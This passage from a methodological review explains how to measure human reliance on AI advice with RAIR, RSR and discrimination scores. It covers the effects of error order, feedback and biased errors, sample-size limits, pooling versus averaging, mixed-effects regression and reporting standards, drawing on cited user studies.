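|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 52 | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Model H | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A reader can see from these rows that the two sets of scores come from different mixes of items. Adjusting for the difference requires the same four counts and both rates for each level of difficulty. A two-stage study already has these data, except for the difficulty levels. A one-stage study has to get the joint counts from a group that answers the same items without advice, and can report them only as averages.

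## How the order and pattern of AI errors affect the scores

Two studies can have the same joint counts at every level of difficulty and still produce different scores. An AI's errors can come early or late in a session, and they can be spread across all the possible answers or occur mostly on one. People learn about the AI from the errors they notice, and what they learn affects how readily they switch to its answers later.

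Suppose a person gets feedback after every two-option item. They initially disagree with the AI on 20 items. The AI is right on 15 of these and on every item where they agree. The person never examines the advice. They adopt 80% of contrary advice until the feedback first shows an AI error, and 40% after that. In one session, the first error comes at the fifth disagreement and the other four are scattered over the remaining 15. In another, the first error comes at the 15th disagreement and the other four are among the last five.

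| Switch rate by disagreement | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error at the 5th | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| First error at the 15th | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 70% |

One early error halved the person's switch rate, so the 50% average doesn't describe how often they switched either before or after it. RAIR is 51% in the first session and 77% in the second, while RSR is 52% in both. Discrimination is therefore three points in the first session and 29 in the second, although the person never tells good advice from bad. The second score is higher because nearly all the correct advice in that session came while the person still trusted the AI.

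The order of errors can also change RSR if trust recovers. Suppose the person returns to 80% after three pieces of correct advice in a row. If all five errors come at the start, RAIR is 72% and RSR is 52%. If every fourth disagreement is an error, the person returns to 80% just before each new error, so RAIR is 48% and RSR is 20%.

### Sessions with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of whether an AI's earlier advice was right. In its third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. About half discussed each of the five with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for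 the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the right answer that the student had been most confident about. The table shows how often students gave up that answer.

| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

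These are harmful switch rates, so with feedback RSR was 33% after a good record and 79% after a bad one. All these students faced the same kind of item and the same kind of wrong advice. Most of those who resisted the advice after a bad record had probably just learned to distrust the AI, but a researcher who saw only the 79% might credit them with spotting a bad argument. Without feedback, the difference between the two records was not significant.

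The other students saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. With feedback, 25% gave up their right answer after the AI had a good record and 6% after it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The AI's past errors can therefore change the scores even when it offers no arguments.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls with evidence of errors, rather than growing with evidence of success. Their first experiment, in which all 123 students got feedback, partly supports this. When the AI contradicted them, students whose AI was always wrong adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% with an AI that was right half the time, but rose from 80% to 95% with one that was always right. In the third experiment, too, students whose AI had always been right switched to its answer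 more often if feedback had confirmed this (67% against 38%). With about 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be chance, so a good record seems to build trust when people can see it.

Without feedback, people have to judge an AI by other signs, most obviously whether it agrees with them. As with the hotel-review classifier, an expert can learn much more from this sign than someone who is right only about half the time.

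Jones and colleagues removed this sign on purpose by having the AI agree with each student exactly twice in the first four conversations, however accurate it was. Their result is good evidence that people learned little from the conversations themselves, but a knowledgeable person could learn more in ordinary use.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) gives an example of people who apparently judged an AI by how often it agreed with them. Its 234 participants judged hotel reviews in two batches of ten, without feedback on either batch. The AI was right on eight reviews in each batch, but participants' average guess was 5.8. The average agreement and switch rates (66% and 31%) imply that participants' initial answers matched the AI's on only about half of the reviews.

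Feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the rating did not change. On average, ratings moved about half as far as an ideal learner's would have, but the ratings that did change moved about 95% as far.

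A person whose rating stays the same may have changed their mind slightly without reporting it. Even so, a gradual decline in a group's switch rate does not necessarily mean that each person gradually lost trust in the AI. A fall from 80% to 60% could mean that everyone became a little more cautious, or that a quarter of the group stopped following the AI altogether.

People who do react may react to the most recent outcome. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback generally raised trust over time, as people saw the AI perform well. But after someone trusted the AI on an item where it did worse than they would have, their trust fell on the next item, and this drop was associated with worse performance. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that an error can lower RAIR on the items right after it, even when following the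 AI is still the better policy.

### Early and late errors

The simplest test of order is to show everyone the same items and advice, and vary only the point at which the errors appear. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) did this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, using 40 pictures of insects and spiders. A simulated classifier labelled 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. The 111 participants saw either all the correct labels first or all the wrong labels first, and rated their trust after every five pictures.

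Order made a large difference to people who had studied entomology. Those who saw the correct labels first trusted the classifier more on average, and 21 of the 28 reported that their trust fell as the errors appeared. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight reported a rise in trust, although the last 19 pictures were all labeled correctly. Order had no detectable effect on novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way. This fits the earlier point about agreement, because without feedback an error can affect only people who notice it. The study measured trust rather than switching, so it can't show how much RAIR or RSR would have changed.

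Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They asked 110 students to check whether a kitchen's staff followed certain rules, using an AI that searched videos for actions and ingredients. Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Students who saw the AI's strengths first made significantly more mistakes overall, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the things in the first four rules.

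The researchers attribute the extra mistakes to overreliance after a good first impression. That is plausible, but they counted all mistakes, not just those that matched the AI's wrong answers. Students who saw the AI's strengths first also didn't reach the rules it handled badly until near the end, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. The paper also cites a study by Kim and colleagues, which found that reliance fell lastingly after early errors but only temporarily after late ones.

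*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), a larger and better controlled test, found a much smaller effect of order. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had drawn a box around what it identified as a face, and they had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people saw the same 40 images, and the AI was right on 60% of them. For some participants its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second, for others it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%. Each half contained equal numbers of easy and hard images, so difficulty could not explain a difference.

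The order of the AI's errors had a small but significant effect on how closely people's boxes matched the AI's, and no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they considered it. In a second experiment, people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the AI in between. The AI was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of images in the first session and 60% in the second. Its accuracy in the first session had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with it in the second.

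The weaker effect makes sense, because people can usually see whether a box surrounds a face and so need the AI's record less. The change in accuracy was also smaller than in the insect study, where the classifier went from always wrong to always right or the reverse. Order probably matters most when people can recognise some errors but can't check every answer.

He and colleagues used RAIR and RSR to test the effect of the order of AI errors. Between two batches of hotel reviews, three groups looked for faults in the AI's advice and explanations on eight more reviews and received feedback. The AI was right on four of the eight. One group saw the correct advice first, another saw the wrong advice first, and the third saw a random order. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary items, without feedback.

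In the group that saw the wrong advice first, RAIR fell from 0.43 before the exercise to 0.29 after it, while RSR hardly changed (0.59 to 0.61). The differences between orders were not significant, so the fall in RAIR may not be the effect of a bad first impression. Across all three groups, RAIR fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which implies that the other two averaged about 0.36 before and 0.31 after. The group that saw the wrong advice first therefore ended close to the average of the others, and its larger fall came mostly from a higher starting point, measured before anyone had done the exercise. RSR is a rough measure here because each batch contained only two pieces of wrong advice.

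Whatever its order, the exercise may have given people the wrong impression of the AI's accuracy, because the AI was right half the time in the exercise but on 80% of the reviews they were about to judge. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Kahr and colleagues, who found that an AI's accuracy and people's earlier interactions with it both strongly affected reliance.

### Errors that fall mostly on one answer

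If most of an AI's errors are the same wrong answer, a person can treat that answer as a warning. Suppose an AI that diagnoses fevers gives "dengue" too often. When the AI disagrees with a doctor, the doctor rejects its advice if it is "dengue" and adopts it otherwise. How well this works depends on how often the AI's correct advice is also "dengue".

| Contrary advice that is "dengue" | RAIR | RSR |
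|---|---|---|
| 20% of correct advice, 80% of wrong advice | 80% | 80% |
| 80% of correct advice, 80% of wrong advice | 20% | 80% |

The doctor follows the same rule in both rows. In the first, "dengue" is a good sign that the AI is wrong, so the rule gives a discrimination of 60 points. In the second, "dengue" gives no information about whether the AI is wrong, and the doctor rejects most of the AI's corrections without any benefit.

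*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested people with an AI of this kind. Its 46 participants, mostly without medical training, read lists of symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue. The researchers told them beforehand that colds were very common and dengue very rare in Europe. Each person worked with two AIs in random order, judging 60 cases with each. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The AI trained on equal numbers was more accurate in general (82% against 73%), but the researchers selected cases so that each AI was right on 30 and wrong on 30. They don't mention giving any feedback during the session.

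| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination | +13 points | −13 points |
| Participants with RAIR below 0.33 and RSR above it | 7 of 46 | 39 of 46 |
| Participants with both rates above 0.33 | 20 of 46 | 0 of 46 |

Both rates differed significantly between the two AIs (p < 0.001 for RAIR and p = 0.011 for RSR). The threshold of 0.33 is what someone would score by choosing among the three diseases at random. Both AIs were wrong equally often, but a study that used only the balanced AI would have concluded that people were fairly good at using advice, while one that used only the unbalanced AI would have found severe under-reliance.

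The researchers suggest that some participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI. But the higher RSR does not show that they could tell which advice was wrong. With the unbalanced AI, people gave up 25% of their right answers when the advice was wrong but accepted only 12% of its corrections. (In some of the 25%, they may have switched to a third disease.) This resembles the second row of the doctor example, where someone rejects "dengue" whether or not it is correct. Rejecting it was also reasonable for people who had just read that dengue was very rare. The 60 cases were different for each AI, so some of the gap could come from the cases.

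People rejected much of the AI's advice, but it still influenced them. Over the session, their initial answers drifted towards dengue with the unbalanced AI and away from it with the balanced one. For each unit of time in the statistical model, the odds of choosing dengue over a cold rose by about 11% with the unbalanced AI and fell by about 10% with the balanced one. The difference between these trends was significant (odds ratio 1.23, p = 0.003), but the researchers added this analysis after registering their plans, so it needs repeating. If the drift is real, it is another case where initial answers reflect earlier advice.

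### Making the history visible

Researchers can prevent order from favouring one interface by shuffling the items separately for each participant, or by giving half the participants the reverse order. He and colleagues randomised which batch came first and shuffled the reviews within each batch. These methods make groups comparable on average, but people still learn during the session, so the scores apply to a session of that length with that many errors.

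Reporting the rates by block of trials would show such learning and can also reveal carry-over in initial answers. Each block should contain the same mix of correct and wrong advice. Otherwise, a change in the mix could be mistaken for a change in the person. Researchers can then average discrimination across blocks with equal weights, as they can across levels of difficulty. In the opening example, this would bring discrimination close to zero if every block contained both kinds of advice. Each person will have few disagreements with the AI in each block, so researchers usually have to combine data from many people to calculate the rates.

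A paper should also state what feedback people received, when they received it, and whether it covered the practice items. If they received none, the share of their initial answers that matched the advice is worth reporting, because that agreement was much of the evidence they had for judging the AI. If the AI's errors occur mostly when it gives one particular answer, a table comparing its advice with the correct answers would show whether that answer was a useful warning of an error. RAIR and RSR for each kind of advice would show whether people treated that answer as a warning.

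## Estimating the rates from a limited number of decisions

Splitting the data by difficulty, block or kind of advice leaves fewer disagreements in each part, and RSR is often calculated from very few even before a split. Suppose a person answers 20 two-option items with 60% initial accuracy, and the AI is right on 18 of them, so its advice is wrong on only two. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that they are initially wrong on both, which leaves their RSR undefined (zero divided by zero). There is a 48% chance that they are initially right on exactly one. Their RSR then has one usable item and can only be 0 or 1. RAIR has about seven usable items per person.

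The standard error shows how far an estimate typically falls from the true value:

standard error of RSR = √(RSR × (1 − RSR) / usable items)

With a true RSR of 0.7 and four usable items, the standard error is √(0.21/4) = 0.23. Someone who would keep 70% of their right answers in the long run could easily score 50% or 100%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 usable items, which would require a session of about 1,400 items with this AI.

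The table applies the same calculation to five experiments. It assumes a person who is initially right on 60% of the items with wrong advice and has a true RSR of 0.7.

| Experiment | Items with wrong advice | Average usable for RSR | Chance of none | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, each batch | 2 of 6 | 1.2 | 16% | 0.42 |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | 5 of 12 | 3 | 1% | 0.26 |
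| Schemmer and colleagues | 8 of 16 | 4.8 | Under 0.1% | 0.21 |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | 15 of 50 | 9 | Almost zero | 0.15 |
| *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, each AI | 30 of 60 | 18 | Almost zero | 0.11 |

With so few items, a wide spread of individual scores is weak evidence that people differ. In the logic-question study by He and colleagues, people who judged their own performance accurately had an average RSR of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.47. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.49, which would require every score to be 0 or 1. The scores would be spread about as widely if everyone had the same underlying RSR but only one usable item each.

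### Participants without a rate

Researchers often drop participants who have no usable item, but this removes more low-skilled participants than high-skilled ones. Suppose half the participants are experts who are right on 90% of items and keep 90% of their right answers when the advice is wrong, and half are novices who are right on 30% and keep 40%. The true average RSR is 65%. If each participant sees two items with wrong advice, 1% of the experts and 49% of the novices have no usable item. Dropping them raises the average to 73%.

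Dropping people whose RAIR is undefined removes the skilled instead. If the AI is right on four items, an expert has a 66% chance of getting all four right alone, which leaves no mistake for the AI to correct. A novice's chance is less than 1%. The average RSR then describes mostly experts and the average RAIR mostly novices, so adding them to get discrimination combines averages from two different groups.

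Researchers can also fill in the missing values. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* sets a missing rate to 50%, on the grounds that this represents neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. But 50% is low for that study, where the group averages on RSR were between 73% and 89%. The substitution probably had little effect on the results, because few participants can have lacked a usable item. In the 20-item example, filling in 50% would lower a true average of 70% to 67%, and filling in zero would lower it to 59%.

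He and colleagues give formulas for both rates but no rule for when a denominator is zero. The p-value of one of their correlations fits a sample in which all 50 people who overestimated themselves had an RSR in both batches. With two wrong-advice items per batch, it is very unlikely that all of them did, so the researchers may have filled in a value, perhaps zero, where the RSR was undefined. If so, the low RSR of people who overestimated themselves (0.27) would partly reflect how rarely their initial answers to the wrong-advice items were right.

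### Pooling decisions or averaging people

A researcher can pool all the decisions in a group and calculate one rate, or calculate a rate for each person and average the rates. Suppose an expert and a novice each get 50 pieces of correct advice and 50 of wrong advice. The expert is initially right on 80% of items and the novice on 40%. Neither can tell good advice from bad. When the advice contradicts their initial answer, the expert adopts it 20% of the time and the novice 60%.

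| | Corrections accepted | Right answers given up | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0 points |
| Novice | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 points |
| Pooled | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 17 points |
| Average of the two people | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The pooled rates measure the group's decisions taken together, such as the share of all the AI's corrections that the group accepted. A hospital counting patients would want to know this. The averages describe how a typical participant treats advice. Pooling gives a discrimination of 17 points here because the novice supplies most of the mistakes and the expert most of the right answers. Differences between people distort the pooled result much as differences in item difficulty do.

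*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* averages individual rates for a similar reason. According to the paper, participants with low initial accuracy raise the pooled RAIR and lower the pooled RSR. That is true only if they also switch more readily than others, as the novice does. If they switched less readily, they would lower the pooled RAIR and raise the pooled RSR.

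Averaging individual rates also has a drawback, because a person with one usable item counts as much as a person with eight. Berger and colleagues averaged individual rates within each data set for which they had initial answers. Bo and colleagues pooled all the decisions in each condition, which was sensible because each person answered only two law-school questions.

### A regression model of switching

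A mixed-effects logistic regression avoids having to choose between dropping people and ignoring the differences between them. It predicts each decision to switch or stay, using the items where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. For an experiment that tests an explanation, the model is

log-odds of switching = a + b × AI correct + c × explanation + d × (AI correct × explanation) + person effect + item effect

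The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of switching. "AI correct" is 1 for correct advice and 0 for wrong advice, and "explanation" is 1 for people who see one. The last column of the table gives the values implied by the average rates in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, which used highlighted words as the explanation. These values leave out the person and item effects.

| Coefficient | What it means | Hotel reviews |
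|---|---|---|
| a | Log-odds of adopting wrong advice without an explanation | −0.94 |
| b | How much higher the log-odds are for correct advice, without an explanation | 0.07 |
| c | How much the explanation changes the adoption of wrong advice | 0.12 |
| d | How much more it changes the adoption of correct advice | 0.30 |

The coefficient d is the interaction, and a positive value means that the explanation improved discrimination. If c is positive and d is zero, the explanation only made people switch more often.

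The person effect raises or lowers one person's log-odds on every item. It would account for the difference between the expert and the novice and remove the false 17 points. Someone with no usable item for RSR can stay in the analysis, because their responses to correct advice still show how readily they switch. The item effect accounts for advice that persuades nearly everyone or almost no one. Ideally, the model also lets the effect of AI correctness vary between people and the effect of the explanation vary between items. Otherwise, the interval around d may be too narrow.

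Results can vary more between questions than between people. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people read a language model's case for an answer and then researched the question online. In the main model, the standard deviation in log-odds was 0.85 for question effects and 0.29 for person effects. Starting from a probability of 50%, an increase of one standard deviation would raise the probability to 70% for a question effect and 57% for a person effect. A study with two questions, such as the law-school task, therefore provides little evidence about other questions, however many people take part. The paper acknowledges that the model also estimated almost no variation between topics, a sign that the data were insufficient to estimate every effect.

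*Confirmation bias* also tested AI correctness and the research procedure together in one statistical model. People moved more towards the language model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong (odds ratio 2.06).

### Why two separate tests are not enough

Many studies test reliance on correct and wrong advice separately. *From Text to Trust* (2025) compared three ways of supporting predictions about income and reoffending, two of which added a language model's analysis. It tested overreliance and underreliance separately and found no significant difference in either. Separate tests can miss an improvement that a combined test would detect. Suppose an explanation lowers both overreliance and underreliance by five points, each with a standard error of three. Neither change is significant (p = 0.10). But if the two estimates are independent, the gap between agreement with correct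 advice and agreement with wrong advice has grown by ten points with a standard error of 4.2, which is significant (p = 0.02).

Two significant tests can also mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* asked people to identify birds with an AI's help. One group saw highlighted parts of the picture, another saw similar pictures from the AI's training data, and a third saw both. RAIR and RSR each differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007 and p = 0.008). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the averages. The odds ratio is the odds of adopting a correction divided by the odds of giving up a right answer.

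| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Discrimination | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 29.9 points | 5.5 |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 16.8 points | 2.5 |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 28.3 points | 3.7 |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 23.1 points | 2.7 |

The paper concludes that example pictures made reliance on the AI more appropriate and self-reliance less appropriate. A simpler reading is that the pictures made people switch more. Discrimination was no higher with them than with no explanation, although differences in that column have standard errors of about seven points. (With many bird species to choose from, some of the lost right answers may also have gone to a third option.)

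### Log-odds or percentage points

Whether discrimination changed can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the bird study, showing people similar pictures lowered discrimination by only 1.6 points compared with no explanation, but lowered the odds ratio by a third. The odds ratio fell more sharply because the share of right answers given up rose from 11% to 21%, and a ten-point change is larger in log-odds when it starts near zero.

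The two scales can give opposite signs. Suppose an explanation raises the adoption of correct advice from 50% to 65% and of wrong advice from 10% to 20%. Discrimination rises by five percentage points, but d is negative because the odds of adopting correct advice grow 1.9-fold while the odds of adopting wrong advice grow 2.25-fold.

Percentage points are easier to convert into numbers of patients or errors, while log-odds, like the sensitivity measure, account for how rarely people switch. A researcher should choose the main scale before seeing the data and also report the other. The logistic model can supply both because it predicts a probability of switching for each combination of advice and condition.

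*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* includes a good example of such a check. Its AI never gave wrong advice, so its main interaction was between abstention and self-rated expertise. The interaction was significant in log-odds (1.05, p = 0.016) and stayed significant when the researchers recalculated it in percentage points. They also calculated standard errors that accounted for each person making two decisions.

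### How many people a study needs

A change in discrimination is calculated from four uncertain rates, so detecting it takes many people. The hotel-review experiment would have needed about 600 people per group, instead of the 100 it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the 6.9-point gain.

Studies usually plan their sample sizes for an easier test. He and colleagues based their target of 244 people on a default "moderate" effect in a comparison of averages. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calculated that 34 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference in one rate between its two AIs. It tested RAIR and RSR separately, then took the larger effect size for RAIR as confirmation that the unbalanced AI affected RAIR more. It had both rates for each of its 46 participants, so it could have tested directly whether the effect on RAIR was larger.

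Bo and colleagues took a better approach, using pilot data to choose a sample size for the ratio they cared about. They calculated that they needed about 200 answers per condition and recruited 100 people to give two each. This treats two answers from one person as if they came from two people, which overstates the statistical power if some people switch more readily than others.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used simulation instead. The researchers took pilot data from 57 people and fitted a mixed model of switches towards the AI's answer. They then replaced the estimated effects with ones they considered plausible and simulated studies of up to 500 people. With 300 people, the simulated studies detected the effects more than 80% of the time. The smallest effect they planned for was 0.6 in log-odds, twice the interaction in the hotel reviews. The same method would work for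 an interaction with AI correctness, and researchers can use it to check whether adding people or adding wrong-advice items helps more.

### A minimum report

Comparing the measures between tasks, as Raees and Papangelis recommend, requires the number of decisions behind each rate, which papers often omit. Bo and colleagues, for example, publish rates and p-values without these counts. In their study, 36% of initial answers to the law-school questions were right and half the advice was correct, so initial answers should have matched correct advice about 18% of the time. Yet only 12.9% of answers were excluded from the analysis for agreeing with the advice. A table of outcomes would probably explain the mismatch.

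The running example shows what a paper should report for each condition.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| Item selection | 100 two-option items, AI right on 70, with the rule for choosing them |
| Advice timing | After an initial answer to each item |
| Outcomes with correct advice | 45 right answers kept, 0 abandoned; 10 mistakes corrected, 15 kept |
| Outcomes with wrong advice | 9 right answers kept, 6 given up; 0 mistakes corrected, 15 kept |
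| RAIR (95% interval) | 10/25 = 40% (23% to 59%) |
| RSR (95% interval) | 9/15 = 60% (36% to 80%) |
| Discrimination (95% interval) | 0 points (−29 to 28) |

A study of many people should report how many of them contribute to each denominator and how it treated those whose denominator was zero. Its confidence intervals must account for several answers coming from the same person. A simple way is to draw participants at random with replacement, keep all of each person's answers together, recalculate the rates, and repeat a few thousand times. Studies should separately count switches to an answer that was neither the person's first answer nor the AI's, and a one-stage study should also report the answers of a group that got no advice.
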